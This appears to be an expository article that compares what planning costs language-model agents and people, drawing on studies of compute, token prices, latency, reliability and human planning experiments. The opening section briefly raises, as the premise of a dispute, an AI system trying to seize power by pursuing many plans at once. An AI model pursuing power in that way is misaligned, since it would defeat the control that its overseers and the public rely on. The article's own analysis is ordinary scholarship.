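# Is planning cheap for language-model agents? Their planning costs compared with those of people

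## What planning is, what it costs, and the claim that it is cheap for AI

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions before taking them, by considering what they would lead to. People plan when they arrange a trip or decide which courses to take for a degree. Language-model agents also plan, or at least produce text that looks like planning. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and a language-model agent is a language model running in a loop, where it reads observations, chooses actions and receives their results. OpenAI's Codex, which writes and edits software, is one such agent.

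Arguments about what language-model agents could do often assume that planning takes them little effort, whereas people must limit how much they plan. One informal version starts from chess programs, which have a reputation for switching aims from move to move, while a human player picks one or two lines of attack and keeps to them. By analogy, an AI system trying to seize power could pursue a thousand plans at once, while a human army needs one plan simple enough for everybody to follow. A reply to this argument is that language-model agents are particularly weak at planning even moderately long tasks and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. If so, the first agents capable of serious harm might need more effort than people do to make a good plan, and might plan less. The dispute concerns these early, relatively weak agents, not a hypothetical superintelligence.

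Both sides could be right, since "planning" covers several activities and "cheap" has several meanings.

### Planning, habit and carrying out a plan

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), a review, defines planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. This definition fits people better than machines, in which mental simulation is hard to identify. Under a test from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which works for both, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. A program that prints a list of steps and then ignores it fails this test, as does one that adopts the first list it produces without predicting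 the consequences of the steps.

Habit is the main alternative to planning. It repeats what worked before in the same or similar situations, which makes it fast, but it needs past experience to draw on. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe planning as slow and computationally demanding, but able to find good actions in situations the planner has never met. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* compares the two in a simulation of prey escaping a predator. The planning prey could simulate up to 5,000 future states. The habit-driven prey chose from a stock of action sequences that had earlier led to safety, favouring those with higher rewards, and ran the chosen sequence to the end wherever the predator went. The researchers took these sequences from the planning prey's successful escapes, so the habits themselves came from earlier planning.

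In machine learning, the counterpart of habit is a learned policy, a rule fixed by training that selects the agent's action in a given situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that planning during the task and learning a policy beforehand differ in the resources they use when run and in how they fail.

Behaviour that looks from outside like a reflex may contain planning. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no explicit model of the game, but simple classifiers trained on its internal activity could predict the direction in which it would later push each box. The activity also showed the network extending routes, abandoning infeasible ones and finding longer ways round.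 When the researchers altered these internal plans, the network's behaviour changed to match. A language model that writes a sensible next action with no visible deliberation could also be planning internally, and the computation this uses is easy to overlook.

Carrying out a plan is different from making one. An agent can choose a good sequence of steps and then make a mistake in one of them, or lose track of which it has completed. It may also have to revise the plan, meaning change or replace it after the work has begun. A score for finishing whole tasks depends on all of these, so a low score alone does not show that the agent planned badly.

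### Why looking ahead is expensive for any planner

A planner with *b* options at each of *d* steps has *b*^*d* possible sequences. Five options and ten steps give 5^10, or about 9.8 million sequences, and an eleventh step raises the total to about 49 million. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* notes that even the best supercomputers cannot follow every line of a chess game to the end. Evaluating deep trees of possibilities uses time, working memory and metabolic energy in a person, and processor time in a machine.

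This growth limits how much speed helps with exhaustive planning. With five options at each step, a machine that examines sequences a thousand times faster than a person can look only about four steps further ahead in the same time, because 5^4 is 625 and 5^5 is 3,125.

Any planner that copes with a large problem therefore leaves most of the possibilities unexamined. Search means generating and comparing several possible futures before choosing an action. A planner can limit its depth (how many moves ahead it looks) or its breadth (how many first moves it considers). Reducing the options at every step from five to two cuts the number of ten-step sequences from 9.8 million to 1,024. This helps only if the discarded options were bad, so a small search is much more effective when the planner has learned which moves deserve attention. Kuperwajs and colleagues credit neural networks with extending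 search methods in roughly this way, to the point of superhuman performance on complex planning problems. They also observe that AI planning algorithms don't have to work within the limits of the human mind, which is probably the best general reason to expect planning to be cheap for machines.

Planning is limited by the accuracy of the planner's model of the world as well as by computation. Looking further ahead reveals later consequences but also, *Physical AI* warns, exposes more of the error in that model. The rules of chess determine exactly what position each move produces, but no such rules determine how a colleague will answer an email or what an unfamiliar piece of software will do with a command. A deeper search built on wrong predictions may only use more computation to reach a bad plan.

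### How a language-model agent works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. Producing one token takes one forward pass, or one run of the network. Providers charge for each token the model reads or writes. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces the next token. Many current models also write reasoning tokens to work through a problem before they answer or act. Longer reasoning requires more forward passes, costs more money and takes more time.

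An agent adds a loop around the model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the loop in Codex, which takes a user's input and has the model generate either a tool call or a response. A tool call is a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as run a command. If a user asks for a fix to a faulty program, the model might first generate a call to run the program's tests. The software runs them and adds the output to the context. The model then generates a call to open the file that seems to be at fault, and once the file's contents are in the context, it proposes a change. The loop continues until the model generates a reply to the user instead of another tool call.

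The text the model must read therefore grows as the work goes on. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and could use up the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, for one call to the model. A plan written at the start shares that space with every file and error message that arrives later.

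Planning can take place at several points in this process. Some may happen inside the forward pass, with no intermediate text. The model may also compare alternatives in its reasoning tokens, write a plan that stays in the context for later steps, or call a classical planner, a conventional program that searches for a plan in a formally described problem. These options differ in how much computation they use and how they can fail, and the agent or its designer must also decide how often to use them. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) reports that agents that always plan use a lot of computation and do worse on long tasks, and that never planning also limits performance.

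### Four costs and four meanings of "cheap"

Planning takes compute, energy, money, and time, and the resulting plan may not work. For a language model, the resources are processor operations, electricity, payment for tokens, and waiting time, while for a person they are mental effort, metabolic energy, wages, and working hours. For both, the failure rate measures how often plans do not work.

The four do not rise and fall together. Ten planning attempts run side by side use ten times the compute and money of one attempt, but may take hardly any longer. A provider can cut its prices without saving any electricity. A manager who spends an afternoon planning uses very little energy, but the employer still pays for the afternoon. Weighing one of the four against another requires an exchange rate. *Physical AI* includes one in its general formula for decisions, as a coefficient that converts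 time or energy into the same units as the benefit of the task.

"Cheap" is just as ambiguous. The reading most favorable to AI is a low price per unit of thought, based on comparing the price of a thousand tokens with the price of a minute of a person's attention. This reading leaves out how much thought a plan needs and whether the plan works.

Counting only the plans that work can raise the cost per plan and change which model is cheapest. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of a correct answer from language models released in 2024 and early 2025. On two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.00005 per correct answer, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out reasoning before it answers, cost about 23 times as much. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model was more expensive, at $15.33 a problem against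 $2.03 for o3-mini. (Both figures assume that a human expert takes over whenever that would cost less.) These models are now old, and the tasks were arithmetic and exam questions rather than plans. But a low price per token is also little use to someone buying plans if the model rarely produces one that works.

A plan can also be cheap relative to what it gains. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, by Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, defines the best planning strategy as the one that maximises the expected value of carrying out the resulting plan, minus the cost of the mental operations used to make it. Fifty dollars' worth of planning is trivial for moving a factory to another city but excessive for choosing lunch. On this definition, the planner should stop once further thought costs more than the improvement expected from it. Even an agent with nearly free tokens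 may reach that point early, if further thinking does not improve the plan.

Finally, planning can be cheap compared with having a person do the same work to the same standard, which is the comparison at issue in the dispute about AI agents. Erol and colleagues set the cost of a correct human answer roughly equal to the expert's fee, because they assume that qualified experts are almost always right. That seems reasonable for exam questions with known answers. But human plans often fail, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of failures for people as well as for AI agents.

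### The cost of a plan that works

Cost per success, the expected cost of attempts and checks until one plan works, puts price and reliability into a single number. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts up to the first success is 1/*p*. Erol and colleagues accordingly divide the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. Their formula has no charge for checking, which matters little when a benchmark comes with an answer key. Somebody who wants a working plan usually has to find out whether it works, and has to pay for that each time:

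cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / probability of success

If an attempt costs $2, a check costs $5 and half of all attempts succeed, the average cost per success is (2 + 5) / 0.5, or $14. Making the attempts free would lower that only to $10, because each success would still require two $5 checks on average. Raising the success rate to 0.9 at the original prices would lower it further, to about $7.80, while a success rate of 0.1 would raise it to $70. With numbers like these, reliability and the cost of checking matter more than a fall in token prices. Token prices matter more when a check costs almost nothing, as when a computer can test the result automatically.

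The formula assumes that the check detects every failure. If the check instead accepts every good plan and one in five bad plans, then at a success rate of one half, one accepted plan in six will be bad, and the buyer will not know which. Errors that build up over the steps of a long task also lower the success rate.

The formula also assumes that failures do no harm beyond the wasted attempt. That is true of a draft that somebody reads and throws away, but not of a plan that can only be checked by carrying it out. At a success rate of one half, the planner should expect one failure before the first success, so if each failure does $100 of damage, the $14 plan costs $114 on average. Some failures also rule out another try, in which case the formula does not apply.

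The assumption that attempts are independent is the easiest to get wrong, because a published success rate is usually an average over many tasks. Suppose each attempt costs $7, and an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, which suggests a cost per success of $14. The true cost is about $7.80 on the easy tasks and $70 on the hard ones, an average of nearly $39. Repeated failure on a task suggests that it is a hard one, so the next attempt is probably less likely to succeed than the average implies. Erol and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the cost for each problem separately, and they treat the cost as infinite when a model never solves the problem, however little each attempt costs.

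## What planning costs people

Psychologists can't observe planning directly, so they infer it mostly from people's choices. They write a computer model of how someone might think ahead, fit it to the moves people make, and test how well it predicts those moves. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe search through a decision tree as the dominant framework for such models. Fitting a different model to the same behaviour sometimes gives a different estimate of how far ahead people look.

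### How a model of human planning works

A decision tree starts at the current situation and branches into the available actions. Each action leads to a new situation, which branches again. Since nobody can follow every branch, a model of human planning needs a way to evaluate partly explored branches, a rule for choosing which branch to extend, and a rule for stopping.

Four-in-a-row, a larger relative of tic-tac-toe, shows how these parts work together. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, too many for a person or a program to search exhaustively. The model that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe gives each position a rough value by counting features such as partly completed lines, multiplying each count by a weight, and adding the results.

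The model then applies best-first search, which always extends the line that currently looks best. It lists a few candidate moves and values the position after each. It then lists the opponent's replies to the most promising move, assumes the opponent will choose the one that is worst for the player, and passes the value of that reply back to the original move. If the original move now looks poor, the search turns to another. It also discards branches with low values.

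To reproduce human mistakes, the model also adds random noise to its values and ignores some features at random on each move, which Kuperwajs and colleagues interpret as lapses of attention. A player can therefore lose by overlooking a visible line, even after searching deeply enough. When fitted to real players, the model searches more deeply and overlooks fewer features for experts than for novices.

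### When another step of thought is worth it

On the resource-rational account, a planner stops once further thought costs more than it is expected to gain. Applied to a single mental step, the simplest version of this rule is

value of a step = expected value of the best plan after the step − value of the best plan now − cost of the step

Information that cannot change the choice is worth nothing, however interesting it may be.

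Suppose one route is known to be worth 5 points, and another has a hidden reward that is equally likely to be −10, −5, +5 or +10. Without looking, the planner would take the known route, because the hidden reward averages zero. Looking improves the outcome only if the reward turns out to be +10, which happens one time in four and gains 5 points. Looking therefore gains 1.25 points on average, so the planner should give up at most that many points to look. If the known route were worth 10 points, looking could not improve the outcome, and the planner should not spend any points on it.

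This simple rule can stop too early because it evaluates only one step of thought at a time. If the known route is worth 12 points and the alternative contains two hidden rewards, no single look can change the choice, but two looks that both reveal +10 would. The full rule therefore counts the later thinking that a step makes possible, so deciding what to think about is itself a planning problem.

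Researchers developed this version of the account and tested it with a game that made the steps of planning visible. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web, trying to collect as many points as they could in three moves. Sixteen places in the web held hidden rewards or penalties. Clicking on a place revealed its value and started a three-second delay. Each click represented a mental step, and the delay represented the cost of that step. In the first experiment, 95 people each played 25 rounds.

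Participants earned an average of 0.92 points a round less than the best possible score for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. About 82% of their clicks went to a route that was the best or tied for best at the time, compared with 52% for random clicking. The optimal model best fit 45 of the 95 participants, and forms of best-first search best fit another 41. These two groups are hard to tell apart because best-first search is close to optimal in this web.

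Later experiments separated them by moving the large rewards. Participants tended to look first at the ends of the routes and work backwards when the biggest gains and losses were there, and they checked the early places when the big values were near the start. In seven of eight settings, the optimal model predicted people's clicks better than any combination of the usual rules of thumb. But people gave too little weight to how far ahead the best route was when deciding whether to stop, and they preferred to explore forwards from the start even where the order made no difference.

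These experiments probably make human planning look better than it is. Revealed numbers stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them, and the webs were small and completely predictable. The results support only the claim that people spend planning effort sensibly when its price is clear and memory doesn't limit them.

Kuperwajs and colleagues studied planning under more natural conditions by analyzing 12.5 million online chess games. They used Stockfish, a chess program, to estimate how much a deeper search would improve the choice of move in each position. Players thought for longer when the estimated improvement was larger, and this tendency was stronger among better players.

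### How far ahead people look

In four-in-a-row, models that fit expert players well search about five moves deep. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such a model as their standard of expert play in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. The link between depth and skill is less settled in chess. A 1946 study asked players to talk through their thinking and found no difference between strong and weaker players. Later experiments put players under time pressure or made them count backwards, to disrupt search while leaving pattern recognition intact, and experts' play suffered more than novices'. Kuperwajs and colleagues mention a compromise, that novices become experts through better search and experts become grandmasters through better pattern recognition.

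People aren't experts at most of the planning problems they face in ordinary life. Collins and colleagues therefore made 121 board games, almost all new to their participants, by varying things like the size of the board, the number of pieces per turn, and whether completing a line won or lost the game. In one study, 238 people read the rules, saw an empty board, and estimated how likely each side was to win.

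The researchers compared these judgements with several models that simulate games. In their preferred model, each simulated player looks only one move ahead, scores each move for how well it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, and then chooses with some randomness. The model plays about six such games to the end and estimates the odds from the results. It explained 81% of the variation in people's judgements across the games. That is about as much as any model could explain, since the judgements of one half of the participants predicted those of the other half equally well. A model based on experts, which searches more moves ahead, explained 65%, and a model that plays at random explained 47%.

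The shallow model evaluated about 500 times fewer board positions than the expert one. People's estimates were still fairly accurate, explaining 62% of the variation in the true values across the 78 games for which the researchers could calculate the result of perfect play. The shallow model also generally captured how beginners chose their moves. "Shallow" here means that little thought goes into each simulated move. A person who plays out a whole game in their head this way still gets some idea of how it will end.

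People also plan less when the future is harder to predict. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, each with 100 participants, in which people moved down a triangle of treasure chests, going left or right at each step. Each chest had a number from 1 to 9 on it. One experiment made some of the numbers meaningless, another redrew the numbers further down as the player advanced, and the third sometimes reversed the player's choice of direction. In all three, the time people took before their first choice fell steadily as the game became less predictable.

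Some of this is sensible. If the game reverses half of all choices, left and right lead to the same odds and there is nothing to plan. But people who think for less time aren't necessarily planning fewer steps ahead. *Human planning in stochastic environments*, an earlier version of the work, concluded that planning depth fell as unpredictability rose. In the published version's best-fitting models, depth stays constant and differences in value affect choices less as unpredictability rises. Lei and colleagues still count this as less effort, since a precise choice takes more mental resources than a rough one. The finding about response times is firmer than either explanation for it.

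Unpredictability also raises the chance that a plan will need replacing, and people seem to take this into account. *Anticipated replanning costs influence resource-rational adaptation of planning depth in probabilistic environments* reports that the expected cost of replanning affects how deeply people plan in the first place.

### What people pay

Of what planning requires of people, time is the easiest to measure. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite brain recordings in which people simulated future states at about 800 milliseconds per state, which is probably the pace of consciously experienced planning. At that rate, following ten lines for five moves each would take 40 seconds. Other recordings show sequences with only 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. Researchers don't yet know whether the fast and slow sequences do different jobs in planning, so the 40 seconds is only a rough guide.

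Hurrying makes each step less reliable. Prystawski and Goodman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, taught people how five lights in a chain were connected, two neighbours at a time. Participants then had to use the state of one light to work out whether another, up to four links away, was on or off. The task tests reasoning rather than planning, but both proceed step by step. The researchers analysed results from 162 participants, half of whom had five seconds for each answer and half of whom had no time limit.

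The researchers expected hurried participants to manage neighbouring lights and fail on distant ones, because they would have no time to work through the chain. Instead, accuracy dropped for neighbours too. The results look like people still going through the chain but making more mistakes at each link. Such mistakes add up. With a 10% chance of error per link, an answer four links away would be right about 70% of the time, and with a 20% chance, about 56%, barely better than guessing. (These figures allow for pairs of errors that cancel out.)

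Using working memory takes effort, and its capacity also limits how much people can plan. Someone comparing three routes has to remember the first while exploring the others, and extra time doesn't help if they have already forgotten it. Most models omit this limit and assign the same fixed penalty to every mental step. Kuperwajs and colleagues list how best to search with limited memory as an open question in the field. Writing things down solves part of the problem but takes more time.

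Planning also feels like work. Lei and colleagues cite evidence that how deeply people plan varies with how much they mind mental effort, so two equally skilled people may reasonably stop planning at different points on the same problem. People also can't give the attention they spend on a plan to anything else, and in a job, the other work they could have done is often the largest cost of planning.

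Energy, by contrast, hardly matters. By the usual estimate, the brain uses about 20 watts, and hard thinking adds little to this. Over an hour, that comes to 0.02 kilowatt-hours, or about 17 food calories. Even if all of that energy went to planning, its value would be trivial compared with that of an hour of the person's time. Comparing the energy use of brains and computers therefore does little to explain why people ration planning.

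### Shortcuts, and the mistakes that come with them

Dividing a problem into subgoals is among the most effective ways to reduce the work of planning. Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, using a computer game in which people rebuilt the outline of a tower from blocks. They couldn't move a block after placing it, so an early mistake could make the rest of the tower impossible. In simulations, a search for a complete sequence of placements examined about 81 arrangements for the smallest third of the towers and about 110,000 for the largest third.

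With subgoals, such as finishing the base before thinking about the top, the same search needed only around 14 arrangements in total on the towers that all the tested strategies could finish. But a strategy that chose each subgoal without considering the next reached a dead end on 68% of the problems. Considering one further subgoal cut the dead ends to 17% and the arrangements to about nine. It also meant assessing an average of 1,141 possible subgoals instead of 111, so part of the work had moved from placing blocks to choosing what to build next.

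People seem to make that choice with little effort. When Binder and colleagues offered participants two subgoals of the same size, they picked the easier one 73% of the time, after an average of 6.7 seconds. Another group had needed about 10 seconds to plan even one of these subgoals, so participants were apparently judging difficulty without solving either problem. In two further experiments with 100 people each, strategies that took account of later subgoals predicted choices better than the short-sighted strategy did. However, about a quarter of the participants said that they rarely or never considered the difficulty of later subgoals.

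Pruning means abandoning a branch before reaching its end. People do it especially when a branch begins with a large loss. This saves effort, since most branches that begin badly also end badly, but it fails when the loss is necessary for a larger gain. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a task in which the best sequence required accepting large losses early on, and people tended to discard the branches that began badly. Similarly, someone who rules out any job with a lower salary may never find out where such a job would have led.

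*Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* reports that people also prune unlikely branches, and do so efficiently, while shortening the branches that remain. However, participants gave too little weight to uncertain outcomes in general, and the effort this saved did not justify the loss. Older participants did worse than younger ones, possibly because they planned less deeply, chose more erratically, and discounted uncertain outcomes more. Pruning an unlikely event also leaves a planner unprepared if it happens.

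A planner can simplify a problem before searching for a solution. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) argue that people plan with a simplified picture of the task, whereas standard theories assumed that they start with a complete picture and then look for shortcuts through it. Someone crossing a crowded room, for example, needs to consider the table in the way but can ignore the bookshelves. A good simplification keeps only what affects the plan, but a planner may leave out something that turns out to matter.

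The treasure-chest players simplified too. The models that best matched their choices treat the game as if nothing in it were uncertain, which avoids averaging over all the ways it might go. In the version with numbers that changed along the way, that calculation grew so fast that Lei and colleagues left it out of their comparison as implausible for a human mind. The shortcut makes planning possible, but the resulting plan doesn't allow for things going wrong.

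Habit saves the most effort, because it can replace search entirely. A well-known experiment called the two-step task tries to distinguish habit from planning. Each first choice usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another, and a choice within that pair may pay money. Suppose a player wins after reaching the less likely pair. A player acting from habit would tend to repeat the first choice, because a reward followed it. A planner would switch, because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the winning pair. People show a mixture of both patterns. However, Kuperwajs and colleagues warn that a sophisticated form of habit learning can look like planning in this task, and that planning with a mistaken idea of the rules can look like habit.

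People can also combine habit with planning. In one model, the planner searches a few steps ahead and relies on remembered values for everything beyond that. A commuter who finds a road closed, for example, might work out how to reach the next familiar junction and not think about the rest of the route. But remembered values may be out of date, so even a careful plan to reach the junction can fail if the usual road beyond it has also closed.

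### What this means for a comparison with AI

People plan little because planning takes time and attention that they need for other things, and they can often get a good enough result without much of it. But the number of steps in a person's plan can understate the work behind it. An expert who considers five moves relies on years of practice to choose them, and someone following a habit may be relying on planning done long ago. A fair comparison with a language model has to count this earlier learning for both or leave it out for both.

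Human planning is also closely tied to action. In the block-building game, participants planned each subgoal before they could touch the blocks, then had only four seconds to place each one, which left little time to plan further. They succeeded after an average of 1.3 attempts, so they were evidently following their plans. Kuperwajs and colleagues also cite brain-imaging studies that link the simulation of outcomes to people's decisions, which is useful because models fitted only to choices can't detect planning that a person ignores. The evidence comes from short laboratory tasks, so it tells us little about annual budgets or New Year's resolutions, which people often abandon. But when a person thinks for ten seconds and then acts, those ten seconds are a reasonable measure of the time the plan took. A language-model agent can write out a plan and then not use it, so the computation used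 to write the plan may not be a measure of the planning that determines what the agent does.

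## What one plan costs a language model

The compute needed to write a plan is the easiest part of a language model's planning to calculate, even if the agent later ignores the plan. It depends mainly on how much text the model reads and writes. Unwritten planning, which happens inside the forward pass, adds no text, so it takes far less compute but is harder to detect.

### How much computation a written plan takes

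A model first reads the prompt, which contains the task and any other context. It can process these tokens together because they already exist. It then writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so adding processors doesn't let it write the end of a plan while it is still writing the beginning. Reading is therefore faster per token than writing, and providers usually charge less for it.

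The arithmetic is similar in both stages. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active ones count. The model also performs attention, which relates the new token to every earlier token in the context. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, give the number of multiplications for one token as

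*P* + 2 × layers × heads × head size × *L*

where *P* is the number of active parameters and *L* is the number of tokens in the context. Layers are the stages that a forward pass goes through in order, and each layer has several attention heads working side by side. Every multiplication comes with an addition, so the number of operations is twice this total.

In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the parameters account for about 1.72 billion multiplications per token. With 16,000 tokens in the context, attention adds another 1.88 billion, more than half of the total. Attention usually takes a smaller share in larger models. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and 100 layers, each with 100 heads of size 128. With 10,000 tokens in the context, attention adds about 26 billion multiplications per token to the 100 billion for the parameters. If the model starts from a short prompt and writes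 10,000 tokens, the context averages about 5,000 tokens, so attention adds about 13%.

Leaving attention out, 10,000 reasoning tokens from this model take

2 × 100 billion × 10,000 = 2 × 10^15 operations.

Nobody can count a brain's operations in the same way, but Carlsmith (2020) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough. At that rate, the 10,000 tokens correspond to two seconds of brain activity.

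However, these estimates are very uncertain. One of Carlsmith's methods, based on the signals between neurons and on learning, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. On that range, the two seconds could be from 0.02 seconds to more than three minutes. Someone who spends 40 seconds thinking through a few lines of a game would use between 4 × 10^14 and 4 × 10^18 operations, and the model's 2 × 10^15 is within that range. The estimates also cover everything the brain does, including seeing and breathing. We can't tell from them whether a person or a model uses more computation to make a plan.

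### From computation to time, energy and money

Measurements of real machines are more useful. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports tests of several models on a machine with eight NVIDIA B300 data-centre chips. With Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters for every token, the machine produced 32,300 tokens a second across all simultaneous requests, or about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. If a model with 100 billion active parameters ran equally efficiently, 10,000 reasoning tokens would take up about one second of the machine's time.

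Wani and colleagues put the cost of buying this machine and running it for five years at $0.00633 per second. At that rate, the reasoning would cost the machine's owner about 0.6 cents. This estimate is probably favourable, because it assumes that the machine is always busy and comes from researchers at Lenovo, which sells such machines.

Paying a provider to run a model costs more. In late May 2026, providers charged $0.30 to $3.60 per million tokens for the six models that Wani and colleagues ran themselves, which is 0.3 to 3.6 cents for 10,000 tokens. All six have far fewer than 100 billion active parameters. With a model priced at $30 per million tokens, the same 10,000 tokens would cost 30 cents.

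Energy is a small part of this cost. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured 869 watts for one B300 serving sixteen users. Eight chips at that power would use about 7,000 joules in one second, or 2 watt-hours, not counting cooling and the rest of the machine. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 0.03 cents. A 20-watt brain uses the same energy in about six minutes.

Most of this energy goes on things other than arithmetic. Manohararajah and Thangarasa calculated that the multiplications and additions for one token of Qwen3-1.7B need 0.89 thousandths of a joule. A B300 used 1,120 times as much per token when serving one user and 391 times as much when serving sixteen. They attribute the difference to layers of software and general-purpose hardware, and to moving parameters and stored context between memory and processor. They are designing a chip to avoid this waste, so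 they have an interest in making it look large. They also estimate that better-tuned software would roughly halve the advantage they claim for the chip. Even so, planning could come to use much less energy even if models have to write just as much.

The user waits much longer than one second, because the machine divides its time among many requests and generates each response one token at a time. On a single B300, Qwen3-1.7B took 2.15 milliseconds per token for one user and 6.35 milliseconds when sixteen users shared the chip. At those speeds, 10,000 tokens would take 22 seconds for a single user and 64 seconds for each of the sixteen. Larger models move more data for each token, although providers can divide that work among several chips. At 100 tokens a second, the user would wait 100 seconds for the same 10,000 tokens.

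If somebody is being paid to wait, the delay can cost far more than the tokens. At a wage of $60 an hour, 100 seconds comes to $1.67, compared with 3.6 cents for the tokens at the $3.60 rate. If the agent works overnight, the delay may cost nothing. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add these costs together:

total cost = price of the tokens + price of delay × waiting time + price of a mistake × probability of a mistake

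They applied this to difficult mathematics questions, using six leading models of the time. When delay cost nothing, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. When delay cost $10 a minute, a mistake had to cost about $10 before reasoning was worth the wait. The models are now out of date, but the calculation shows why the same plan can be cheap for one user and expensive for another.

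### How much reasoning is worth buying

The finished plan is usually a small part of what the user pays for. Wani and colleagues studied 151 model runs on seven benchmarks, mostly using scores and token counts from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In runs with reasoning turned on, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the total cost. So a one-page plan may come with many pages of reasoning that the user never sees.

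Many models have an effort setting that affects how much they reason. To judge whether extra reasoning is worthwhile, Wani and colleagues divide the percentage-point gain in accuracy by the factor increase in generated tokens. A gain of five points for five times as many tokens gives a score of 1, which they treat as breaking even. That threshold is arbitrary, since the value of five extra points depends on the task.

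The table gives their results for moving from a moderate or high setting to the highest one tested. For each move, the increase in tokens is the change in accuracy divided by their score. It is approximate because their figures are rounded.

| Model | Benchmark | Change of setting | Tokens | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond (science) | high to extra high | 1.7 times | +0.3 |
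| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | medium to extra high | 5.9 times | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | medium to extra high | 2.3 times | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | medium to extra high | 3.3 times | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond (science) | high to maximum | 2.7 times | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | high to maximum | 1.6 times | +2.4 |

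If the model writes at a constant speed, the wait grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A user who moves GPT-5.2 to its highest setting on the general-knowledge questions would wait almost six times as long for an extra 1.5 points. Wani and colleagues suggest that accuracy sometimes falls because the model has already reached a good answer and more text introduces distractions. Differences as small as half a point could also be due to chance.

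The first stretch of reasoning is often much better value than further reasoning. For GPT-5.2 on the competition mathematics, moving from no reasoning to medium effort scored 8.0 on their measure, while moving from medium to extra high scored only 1.0. Reasoning helped most on tasks where each step limits the next, such as mathematics and programming, and least on tasks that mainly require knowledge. Planning resembles the first group, so it probably benefits from some reasoning too. But none of the seven benchmarks involves writing a plan, and their questions have answers that somebody can mark, so the same settings may not be best for arranging a conference.

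Models may also write more reasoning than they need. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) inserted a short statement into a model's output saying that it had finished thinking, so it went straight to writing a solution. On two sets of mathematical proofs, this worked about as well as the usual long reasoning and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On most of the other benchmarks, a single attempt was less accurate than with the usual reasoning. The model still wrote out the steps of its solution, so the experiment shows that it could do without some of its deliberation, but not how much it could plan without writing any steps.

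### Reasoning length and human thinking time

People take longer over harder problems, and reasoning models write more text. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared these two patterns in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (*PNAS*, November 2025). They gave people and models the same problems, of seven types, including arithmetic and a set of puzzles called ARC, in which the solver works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid.

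The researchers timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they chose tokens because a model's processing time depends more on its hardware than on the effort a problem takes. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the correlations between people's response times and the number of tokens for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no such relationship. Among problems of the same type, the average correlation was 0.57, so one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The correlation between the averages for the different types was 0.97, but it is based on only seven points.

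The results show that models and people broadly need more work on the same problems. They do not show that models and people use equal resources, because correlation ignores overall scale. Suppose three problems take people 2, 4 and 8 seconds. One model writes 100, 200 and 400 tokens for them, and another writes 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. Both sets of token counts correlate perfectly with the human times, but the second model costs 100 times as much to run at the same price per token.

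Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on the effort setting. They ran two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven types of problem. The correlation across types stayed at about 0.89 at every setting, and the average match within types hardly changed.

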